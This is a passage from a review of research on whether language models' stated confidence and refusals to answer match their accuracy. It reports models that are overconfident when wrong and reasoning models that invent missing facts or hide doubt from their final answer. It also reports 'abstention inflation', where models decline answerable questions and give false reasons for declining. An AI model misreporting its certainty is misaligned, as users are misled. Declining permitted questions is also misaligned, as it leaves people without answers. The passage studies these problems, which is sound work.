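| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 79% | 83% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 72% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 68% | 71% |

The last two columns show that a user learns little from a model's most common confidence value. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated absolute certainty on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, barely above its accuracy on all the questions. The other models were only 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate than average when they stated their most common value.

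The exact numbers in this study need some caution because some of them conflict. If the table shows the distribution of Gemini's replies correctly, about two-thirds of its wrong answers and a similar proportion of its right ones got the top score. Its AUROC could then be no higher than about 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. Qwen3-30B's figures have a smaller conflict of the same kind. Gemini's reported accuracy on GSM8K, 75%, is also surprisingly low for such a capable model on school maths problems.

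Other researchers have found the same clustering. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values when classifying a set of texts, and that more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. They got finer scores by weighting each digit the model might have written by its token probability. Someone with access to those probabilities could then decide more accurately which answers to reject, at no extra cost.

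Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that rounding also depends on the task. When Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated how long people would live, only 18% of its stated confidences were multiples of 5%. When it judged whether a given answer to a question was correct, all of them were. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 29% and 99%. In the first task, the models often seemed to have learned the official statistics on deaths by age and could calculate a probability from them. They may give precise numbers mainly when they have data to calculate from.

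### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then changed only the scale in the prompt and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. They used d′ to measure how well each version separated right answers from wrong ones, counting a confidence as high if it was above 90% or 95% of the scale's maximum. The average d′ was 1.34 on a 0–5 scale, 1.45 on 0–10, 1.59 on 0–20, 1.49 on 0–50 and 1.51 on 0–100.

The 0–20 scale did best in all seven models. GPT-5.2's d′ rose from 1.84 on the 0–100 scale to 1.92 on the 0–20 scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 1.42 to 1.52. Calibration error (ECE) also fell, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini. In smaller tests, the 0–20 scale kept the same advantage when the models chose their words more randomly and when the prompt told GPT-5.2 to act as a careful forecaster.

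Raising the bottom of the scale had the opposite effect. A scale from 20 to 100 made little difference, but with a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's d′ fell to 1.38 and Qwen3-30B's fell from 1.22 to 0.85. The models were told that 60 meant no confidence at all, but most of their replies were still near the top of the scale.

The table shows results for scales with unusual limits. Each cell gives the share of replies that were multiples of five, the share clearly outside the permitted range, and d′.

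| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 94.2% / 0.0% / 1.84 | 96.5% / 0.0% / 1.42 | 95.3% / 0.0% / 1.22 |
| 0–97 | 89.1% / 0.5% / 1.79 | 93.8% / 0.8% / 1.38 | 92.8% / 1.2% / 1.18 |
| 0–73 | 76.8% / 1.8% / 1.71 | 82.4% / 4.1% / 1.28 | 82.6% / 5.8% / 1.05 |
| 7–79 | 74.5% / 2.1% / 1.70 | 80.8% / 4.5% / 1.26 | 81.2% / 6.1% / 1.03 |
| 14–86 | 72.1% / 2.4% / 1.68 | 79.6% / 5.2% / 1.24 | 80.1% / 6.5% / 1.02 |
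| 3–38 | 58.3% / 8.6% / 1.45 | 65.2% / 18.3% / 0.95 | 68.4% / 21.2% / 0.78 |

Even on the 3–38 scale, most of the models' replies were multiples of five. Only about a fifth would have been if the models had simply translated an internal probability onto whatever scale they had. Gemini and Qwen3-30B also gave replies that the scale didn't allow about a fifth of the time.

The differences in d′ are harder to interpret, because changing the scale also moves the cut-off for high confidence, which is 90% of the range. On the 0–10 scale, only a 10 is above the cut-off, while on the 0–100 scale anything from 91 up is. On the 60–100 scale, 95 is only 87.5% of the way up, so a model that kept writing 95 would fall below the cut-off. This may explain part of the differences in d′. The better ECE on the 0–20 scale does not depend on the cut-off, so that scale is worth trying, but the gain is modest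 and other researchers need to confirm it.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Stated confidence is often too high, but not on every kind of question. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, none newer than 2025, and found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

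The table gives averages over the 11 models. The first four rows are simple averages of the published results for each model.

| Questions | Right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Science, multiple choice | 96% | 91% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 94% | 82% |
| General knowledge, true or false | 82% | 92% |
| Logic (LSAT) | 59% | 84% |
| Age at death, within 20 years | 92% | 80.5% |
| Age at death, within 1 year | 9.6% | 34.2% |

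The logic questions were easy for some models and hard for others. Four of the 11 models got at least 95% of them right, and these four were roughly calibrated, except for OpenAI's o3, which was underconfident. The other seven got 37% right on average but stated an average confidence of 78%.

Question sets also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. For example, the model might have to guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and give the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The question is easier with a margin of 20 years and harder with a margin of 1 year.

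The test needs no individual deaths to grade against, because US government life tables give the true probability. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, for a person of sex s who has reached age a, the probability of being right is:

p(k, r | a, s) = Σ S_i(a, s) × q_i(s), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here S_i is the chance that such a person survives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Difficulty is 1 minus the probability for the best possible guess.

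For each model, Michael and colleagues measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. The slope would be 0 for a model that always made the best guess and adjusted its confidence perfectly, and 1 for a model that made the same guesses but never adjusted its confidence. Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. GPT-4o's slope was 0.60 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.05.

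Confidence that varies too little with difficulty is enough to produce this pattern, even if the model has no special tendency to overstate its confidence on hard questions. A model that always stated 85% confidence would be overconfident where it got 60% of questions right and underconfident where it got 97% right. A model can therefore look overconfident or underconfident depending on which questions the tester chose, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one benchmark is a poor guide to the gap on other questions.

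Difficulty can't explain everything, though. In another test, the prompt gave the models a short passage, a question and an answer that it presented as their own. 52% of the answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96% in them, while o3 stated 54%.

### Reasoning before stating a confidence

DeepSeek-R1 and o3 are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, the five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

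Part of this advantage may come from memory. The written reasoning showed strong signs of familiarity with the life tables in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of those from o3. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never showed such familiarity, and their slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.33. It is less clear that reasoning explains their results, because they may not have been reasoning at length. They got only 42% and 45% of the logic questions right, much like the chat models, and long reasoning helps a lot on those questions.

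Podolak and Verma tested the effect of reasoning more directly by varying its length within one model. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller version of R1, 270 questions and a set number of reasoning tokens. If the model stopped reasoning early, their program added "Wait," to make it continue. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning. Confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

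Reasoning also raised accuracy from 41% to 63%, so the two AUROCs come from different sets of mistakes. The comparison is cleaner on the factual questions, where 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53% but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Sampling ten answers and measuring how much they varied gave an AUROC of 0.89 and used a broadly similar amount of compute.

Podolak and Verma suggest that reasoning helps because it brings up other possible answers. A model might first give Cambridge as Charles Babbage's birthplace, then bring up London, and then lower its confidence. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini read only R1's reasoning and estimate which answer R1 would give. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty about that answer predicted R1's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 for R1's own stated confidence, so most of the useful information seems to have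 been in the text. They also conclude that the model has no hidden sense of confidence to report, but one model and 270 questions can't establish that. The prompt also told R1 to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so the gain may depend partly on that instruction.

Not every kind of reasoning makes a model's stated confidence reliable. ChatGPT's results in 2023 were weak, and Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, found that two small models that wrote out their reasoning still stated confidences with AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60 until further training improved them. Perhaps a short chain of steps that leads straight to one answer contains nothing to suggest that the answer might be wrong.

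Reasoning can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence before and after solving logic problems. Its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. The model may have become convinced that its answer was right after producing a long but faulty argument for it.

### Results for frontier models in 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were about things the models couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The others tested spatial reasoning, calculation and the exact wording of well-known books. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

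Gemini got 82.7% of the answers right, so stating that percentage every time would have scored about 0.143. Its confidence therefore carried information about which answers were right. Gemini was one of the weaker models in Dai and Wang's results, but the questions were very different. Recognising that nobody could know a kiosk's colour from memory is probably easier than recognising one's own mistake on an exam question. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25%, the chance of guessing correctly at random, and got somewhat more than that right.

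Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that. For example, a model that got half the questions right and always stated 50% would score 0.25. But no model that states its true accuracy can score worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows serious overconfidence. It was one of the newest models tested, so calibration doesn't automatically improve with each release.

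GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Some reasoning seems to improve the score, but going beyond the standard setting may not help. Part of the improvement could come from GPT-5 answering more questions correctly.

On tasks with mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models it tested. GPT-5.2's stated confidence was much more reliable at the highest level, where the error was 0.008, than at its other levels, where the error reached 0.5.

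*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested the newest models covered here as agents answering questions from evidence. When the evidence was easy to find, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of at least 90. These answers averaged 98.5, but only 83% were right. When the evidence was buried, 22 of its 26 wrong answers had a confidence of 90 or more. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

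## Permission and examples for saying "I don't know"

A prompt can allow "I don't know" in three ways. It can tell the model that it may decline, include "Unknown" in a list of permitted answers, or show a few sample questions answered with "I don't know". An instruction usually doesn't specify how doubtful the model should be before declining. If "Unknown" is a listed option, the model may treat it as a claim about the question rather than about its own knowledge. Examples show the model which questions to decline and, perhaps unintentionally, how many.

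### Permission in the instruction

Park and colleagues use about the simplest wording: "If you don't know the answer, just return 'I don't know'." The prompt in *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) also reassures the model that it is "appropriate" to apologise and decline. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a much more forceful prompt. Its writer claims to face prison and a fine if the model makes mistakes, and asks it to answer only if it is "super confident".

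Yang and colleagues tested their wording on Llama2-Chat 13B, a 2023 model. When they asked it TriviaQA questions without that wording, it got 73.7% right and never declined. When they gave it permission to say "I don't know", it declined 34% of the questions it had got wrong and 12.5% of those it had got right. The refusals were somewhat selective, but the model still answered most of the questions it had got wrong.

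The model did no better on questions that should have been easy to recognise as unknown. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, designed to be beyond the model's knowledge. It declined only 29% of them. It declined 1.5% of another 1,000 questions that it very probably could answer, so excessive caution wasn't the main problem.

### How sure the model should be

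None of these instructions gives a probability. "If you don't know" seems to allow a good guess, while "super confident" doesn't. The right cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining earns nothing. If p is the model's chance of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

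Declining always scores 0, so the model should answer only if this is above 0, which means:

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 2, the threshold is 2/3. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points by answering, so it should decline. With a 70% chance it would average 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points, so it should answer. The threshold is 50% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 9. Most benchmarks use k = 0, which makes any guess worthwhile.

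Conversely, someone who wants answers only when the probability of being right is above t is treating a mistake as t / (1 − t) times as bad as a right answer is good. An 80% threshold makes that ratio four.

In Yang and colleagues' results, permission to say "I don't know" cut right answers from about 74% to 65% and wrong ones from about 26% to 17%. Under the rule, the score per 100 questions rises from about 21 to 30 with k = 2, hardly changes with k = 1, and falls by nine points with k = 0. So for this model, permission helped only someone who minded a wrong answer more than they valued a right one.

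A single score can also hide how well a model chooses which questions to decline. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second scores higher unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 8.4 times the credit for a right one. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it rated safest, so neither the scores nor the error rates show which model is better at choosing what to decline. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare error rates on answered questions only when both models answer the same share.

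The rule works only if the model has a usable estimate of p. A prompt can state the penalty and ask the model to answer only if it is more than two-thirds sure, but this will change little if the model would state 95% confidence in most of its answers, right or wrong.

### Examples made from a model's own mistakes

In-context abstention examples avoid having to describe the cut-off. The recipe comes from Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, who were trying to extract a network of facts from a version of GPT-3 without collecting many false ones. They asked the model for facts listed in Wikidata, a public database, kept the questions it answered correctly, and relabelled the others "Don't know". Their prompt had ten examples, five of each kind. Rewritten as ordinary questions, a shorter version might look like this:

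> Follow the examples. If you do not know the answer, write "I don't know".
>
> Which sport is Hans Ertl known for? Mountaineering.
>
> Where was Ferydoon Zandi born? I don't know.
>
> Who are Nicolas Cage's siblings? Christopher Coppola and Marc Coppola.
>
> Who is Kristin von der Goltz's mother? I don't know.
>
> Which country has the panda as a national animal?

In the last example, Cohen and colleagues used "Don't know" because the model didn't know the name of Kristin von der Goltz's mother. Wikidata lists the mother as Kirsti Hjort, and they gave that name as the answer in another prompt that had no "Don't know" examples. The label therefore describes this particular model's knowledge, and a different model might need different examples. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the label doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from a false belief.

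In a test on 20 people, places and works, adding "I don't know" examples to the prompt raised the share of extracted facts that were true from 77.5% to 82.9%, but lowered the number of true facts per subject from 12.5 to 10.2. These averages imply that the examples removed about 1.5 false facts and 2.3 true ones per subject. That is a good trade if a false fact does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a true one does good. The results varied widely between subjects, so a test on 20 gives only a rough estimate.

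### Two models, two different effects

A later paper, *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), allows a more direct comparison of examples with plain permission. It mainly proposes having one model cross-examine another, but it also tests each of these methods as a simpler alternative. The permission was an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model wasn't sure. The tests used 1,000 questions from each of four sets, including LAMA, a collection of simple facts.

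They report how many of the refused answers were wrong and how many of the wrong answers the model refused. Together with each model's accuracy, these figures give approximate refusal rates for known and unknown questions. Each cell below lists the share of unknown questions the model declined, then the share of known questions it declined.

| Model and device | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
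|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, instruction | 42% / 14% | 46% / 17% | 45% / 29% | 38% / 44% |
| GPT-3, examples | 46% / 5% | 50% / 7% | 58% / 25% | 38% / 14% |
| LLaMA-7B, instruction | 45% / 24% | 33% / 22% | 12% / 13% | 17% / 25% |
| LLaMA-7B, examples | 49% / 32% | 53% / 39% | 53% / 53% | 50% / 75% |

Examples helped GPT-3. On all four sets, it declined fewer of the questions it could answer and at least as many of those it couldn't. On PopQA, with the instruction alone, it had declined questions it could answer slightly more often than those it couldn't, and the examples reversed this.

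With the examples, LLaMA-7B mostly just declined more often. On TriviaQA, its replies separated known from unknown questions about equally well with the instruction (d′ of about 0.35) and the examples (0.34). On Natural Questions, it declined 53% of both known and unknown questions, which is no better than chance. On PopQA, it declined three-quarters of the questions it could answer but only half of those it couldn't.

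The way Cohen and colleagues built these examples may have contributed. They took the "Don't know" questions from the model's mistakes, as before, but used the dataset's correct answers for the other examples, apparently without checking whether the model knew them. LLaMA-7B could answer only 25% of PopQA questions. If they picked the answered examples at random, the model couldn't have answered about three in four of those either, so the prompt didn't reliably separate what the model knew from what it didn't.

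ChatGPT isn't in the table because it often misunderstood the task when given examples. Both models in the table are old, and LLaMA-7B had no chat training. But the contrast shows that adding examples can either improve a model's judgement or only make it decline more often, and the number of refusals alone can't show which.

### What the examples might teach

A model could learn at least three things from such a prompt. It could learn to decline questions like those it tends to get wrong, which is the purpose of the recipe. It could learn to say "I don't know" to certain types of question, such as questions about obscure people. Or it could learn to decline about as often as in the examples.

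LLaMA-7B's results look most like the last of these. It declined 40% to 56% of all questions, depending on the set, when given examples, and 12% to 34% when given the instruction. If the prompt kept the original recipe's half-and-half mix of examples, copying that proportion would produce similar rates. GPT-3 can't have been only copying the proportion, since it declined 13% of questions on LAMA and 41% on Natural Questions.

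Models can copy the form of an example. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they needed more information to answer a question, and counted "Yes" as a sign of not knowing. They then added one simple worked example in which the reply was "No". Mistral-7B said "Yes" less often, and of all the questions it flagged with or without the example, only 2% were flagged both times. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was 5%. When the only change was adding spaces to the prompt, the overlaps were 62% and 77%. Four different examples gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the models were following the "No" and not the content of the question.

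The second possibility, that the model learns a type of question, is a problem for one of the best-known early studies. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 without a definite answer, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. They asked the questions alone, with an instruction, and with both an instruction and examples. Both additions helped, and the instruction with examples raised the largest original GPT-3 model's score by about 28 points over the plain question.

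The score, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A model that flagged every question would score about 47%. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions. Two volunteers averaged 84.9%.

This again tests whether a model recognises unanswerable questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge. GPT-4 got only 42.6% of the answerable questions right, but if it had honestly said "I don't know" to the rest of them, the scoring would have counted those replies as mistakes.

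Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, labelled questions by whether a specific model knew the answer, mainly for training. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-2-7b-chat and usually counted the question as known only if all ten were right. They then fine-tuned the model to give a correct answer to each known question and a refusal to the others. The trained models correctly answered or correctly declined up to 79% of the test questions. An instruction alone also helped, but the model still answered many unknown questions and refused some known ones.

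Cheng and colleagues also varied the cut-off for counting a question as known. A stricter cut-off put more refusals in the training data, and the trained model refused more often. Choosing the cut-off was in effect choosing t in the threshold rule. Requiring ten right answers out of ten suits someone for whom mistakes are very harmful, but it labels as unknown a question the model gets right nine times in ten.

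This shows that the share of refusals matters in training, but its effect in a prompt could be different. None of these studies kept the prompt's questions fixed while changing how many examples were answered "I don't know" or where those examples came in the list. Order could matter too, since the last two of the ten original examples were "Don't know". Another useful test would give a model examples built from a different model's mistakes. If these worked as well as examples built from its own mistakes, the model would probably be learning about question types or refusal rates, not the limits of its own knowledge.

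Examples also don't always have much effect. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, for instance, Llama2-Chat 13B still claimed to know almost every TriviaQA answer.

### An "Unknown" option in a list

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), Ling, Liu and colleagues argue that merely giving a model the option to abstain can stop it from answering questions it could get right, which they call *abstention inflation*. A later version of the paper adds the newer models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

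The models judged whether a conclusion was true or false, given a set of facts. Half the conclusions were true and half false. The 500 problems in FLD are artificial logic puzzles that take up to 20 steps, and the 500 in FOLIO have more natural wording and shorter arguments. Ling and colleagues first ran the test with only "True" and "False" as options, then ran it again with a third option, "Unknown" or "Uncertain". The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

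| Problems and model | Right with two options | Right with three | Chose the third | Right when it still chose true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| FLD, GPT | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| FLD, Gemini | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| FOLIO, GPT | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
| FOLIO, Gemini | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

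On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose the third option for 34.5% of the problems. Neither its position in the list nor relabelling the options A, B and C made much difference.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words, "Triangular" and "Cerulean". The models chose these almost as often as "Unknown", with differences of at most 6.2 points. In one reply, the model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option triggers abstention whatever it is called.

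Multiple-choice questions gave a very different result. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option to questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

Ling and colleagues also made the models answer the true-or-false problems on which they had abstained. The models got 66.1% right, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked why they had abstained, the models cited insufficient facts 94.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the problems, although the given facts were enough to answer every problem.

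### How much of it is really inflation

The 66.1% figure is also evidence of real uncertainty. Suppose the models knew the answer to a share α of these problems and guessed on the rest. Then:

0.661 = α + ½ (1 − α)

This gives α = 0.32, so the models would have known about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Ling and colleagues do the same calculation and call 32% a strict lower bound on the share of abstentions that were unnecessary. But the calculation assumes that each problem is either fully known or a pure guess. If the models had a 66% chance of answering each problem correctly, the result would be the same, even though they wouldn't have known any of the answers for certain.

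The follow-up prompt may also have raised the figure. Besides removing the "Unknown" option, it instructed the models to pay more attention, included encouragement that they could work out the answer, and let them reason again with their first attempt visible.

The original two-option test suggests a lower number. If adding the third option changed only the problems on which the models abstained, the 19.8-point fall in accuracy means they had originally got about 57% of those problems right (19.8 divided by 34.5). If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew only about 15% of those answers. Even if they had been guessing on all of those problems, abstaining would have reduced accuracy by about 17 points, because half of the guesses would have been right.

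The clearest example of the problem is GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where most of the abstentions seem to have been justified. Ling and colleagues present this as their strongest case against real uncertainty, because the model got 61.9% of the problems right with two options but then abstained on 69.4% of them. A model that knew 24% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to get the same accuracy. When they made the model choose on the problems it had declined, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

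Overall, the models were right about 91% of the time when they chose true or false, and 66% of the time when they abstained and then had to choose, so abstaining was a useful sign that they were less likely to be right. Whether they should have abstained depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. With k = 2, the threshold is 66.7%, so answering the declined problems would have gained almost nothing, but with k = 1 the models should have answered them.

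The random-word test is also weaker than it looks, because the instruction still gave the choices as "true, false, or undetermined" (or "uncertain", for FOLIO). A model that classified the conclusion as undetermined had only one label left to pick, even if that label was a random word like "Cerulean". To show that the extra option alone is the trigger, the test would need an instruction that mentions only true and false.

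This wording also makes "Unknown" a claim that the facts don't settle the matter. Both datasets include other problems for which "Unknown" is the correct answer, and the models chose it for 85.1% of those. A model that misses a 12-step proof and picks "Unknown" has made a logical mistake, but it hasn't necessarily reported anything about its own knowledge. That would explain why the models gave the facts as the reason for abstaining, and why they abstained more on longer proofs.

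It may also explain the contrast with multiple choice, where one of the four answers is normally right and "Unknown" rarely describes the question well. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast, because GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% right on LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, but chose "Unknown" for just 5.6% of them. It abstained far too little there, so "little effect" on multiple-choice questions is not entirely a good result.

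Some inflation seems to be real. In four of the six combinations of model and problem set, forced answers were clearly better than guessing, and in one, 83.4% of them were correct. Tests of Google's Gemma 4 models also suggest that training contributes. In the small versions, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and unnecessary abstention, while in the larger ones the extra abstention mostly disappeared. Repeated runs are less informative, because a model that truly couldn't solve a problem would also keep abstaining. The models abstained on all three further attempts for 66.1% of the problems (by coincidence, the same figure as before).

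The exact percentages may not apply to the public versions of the models. Ling and colleagues accessed the models through a partner company that ran them on its own hardware, and they warn that the models performed very differently there.

### Questions that should get no definite answer

True-or-false problems can make models abstain too much, but models often abstain too little when an ordinary request is missing something. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating her weight. Others have false premises, depend on opinion, have no known answer, or concern events after the model's training. The prompts offered no "Unknown" option, and a reply counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the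 problem.

The main measure was how often models abstained on questions that called for it. They abstained on nearly all the questions in a small set with unknown answers and on almost none in a medical set with missing information. Larger models did hardly better. The average was almost the same across versions of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where reasoning improved the answers to complete questions. The researchers made maths problems unanswerable by removing the information before the final question. The reasoning models often invented what was missing and solved the resulting problem. Sometimes doubt appeared in their reasoning but not in their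 final answer.

A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described when to abstain made models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. Such a prompt gives permission in more detail, and the detail may be what helps, since it specifies which defects to look for.

Like Yin and colleagues' test, AbstentionBench mostly covers questions with no definite answer rather than facts that a model does not know. The models tested date from the period of GPT-4o and o1, and the small model that graded their replies agreed with human judgements only 88% of the time. Still, the results are a useful warning that a model can become much better at answering questions without becoming better at declining them.

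### How often newer models decline

At least some frontier models now often decline to answer plain factual questions. On the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' test, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or only partly answered the rest. No model got more than 68% right, so Gemini 4 Argon must have declined or only partly answered at least 31% of all the questions.

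OpenAI's 2025 figures for SimpleQA show that a model can decline much more often than another and still score below zero. With k = 1, the score per 100 questions is −51 for o4-mini, which hardly ever declined, and −4 for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half. The newer model would have scored higher by declining everything, because it was right on only about 46% of the questions it answered.

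A low rate of wrong answers has the opposite weakness, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. To tell whether a model declines the right questions, testers need to run it again and make it answer the ones it declined, as Pan and colleagues do for their Refusal Index.

Developers can train models to decline by giving rewards like the points in the threshold rule. TruthRL, for example, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so k = 1. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained this way with the original models, withholding enough of the original models' less certain answers to match the number of refusals. They measured certainty by how much the meaning of the answers varied when they asked a question repeatedly. About 84% of the questions that the trained models declined were ones the original models had got wrong, compared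 with about 85% of the questions whose answers were withheld. The trained models still made fewer mistakes overall, mainly because training had improved their answers.

The trained models' answer rates were also hard to adjust. They barely moved when Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with a different reward for declining, and earlier researchers, whom they cite, found it difficult to change such a model's answer rate by prompting. This is a drawback because a doctor checking a dose and a quiz player need different thresholds for answering. With an outside filter, each can choose a threshold without retraining the model, but someone using an ordinary chat window usually has only the prompt.

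## Whether the reply survives a change of wording

A model's report on its own knowledge is less useful if it depends on how the prompt is worded. A self-assessment is *stable* if it stays the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, a model should give the same reply, "Yes" or "No", to "Do you know which country has the panda as a national animal?" and "Can you name the country that has the panda as a national animal?"

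A reply can change when the question is asked again in any of four ways. A paraphrase changes the words but not the form of reply requested, for example "how certain are you?" in place of "how confident are you?" A change of scale or format asks for the same judgement in another form, such as a phrase instead of a percentage. Social framing adds irrelevant remarks, such as praise for the model's last answer. Repetition uses the same wording, so any difference between the replies comes from chance, because chat models usually pick their tokens partly at random. A model could reply consistently in one of these cases but not in another.

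### An argument from disagreement

It is tempting to think that a chat model has an inner level of confidence in each answer, and that a well-worded prompt reads it off. There is a short argument against this:

1. If two prompts both read one stable inner confidence, their results should agree.
2. The results often disagree.
3. So at least some prompts do not read it.

The first premise needs a qualification, because two readings of the same quantity can disagree if both are noisy. Psychologists who design tests have a formula for this. Let r_A be the correlation between a model's replies to prompt A and its replies to the same prompt on a second occasion, and let r_B be the same for prompt B. If both prompts read the same quantity and their errors are independent, the expected correlation between them is:

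r_AB = √(r_A × r_B)

If two prompts measure the same thing, and replies to each correlate 0.8 when the prompt is repeated, then replies to one should correlate about 0.8 with replies to the other. Noise could explain a correlation of 0.13 only if replies to the same prompt correlated about as poorly, and such replies would be of little use.

The second premise depends on which of the four changes researchers make and how they measure agreement. The conclusion is also fairly weak, because it doesn't establish which prompt fails or whether there is a single inner confidence to read. Agreement between replies wouldn't prove that there is one either, since a model that replies "95%" to everything would also produce perfect agreement.

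### Three formats on the same questions

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Ghosh, Kumar and Garg reported some of the clearest evidence for the second premise. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, four of them chat models and one a pretrained model without chat training. They asked each model 500 questions from each of six sets, three factual and three mathematical, for a total of 15,000 replies in each format.

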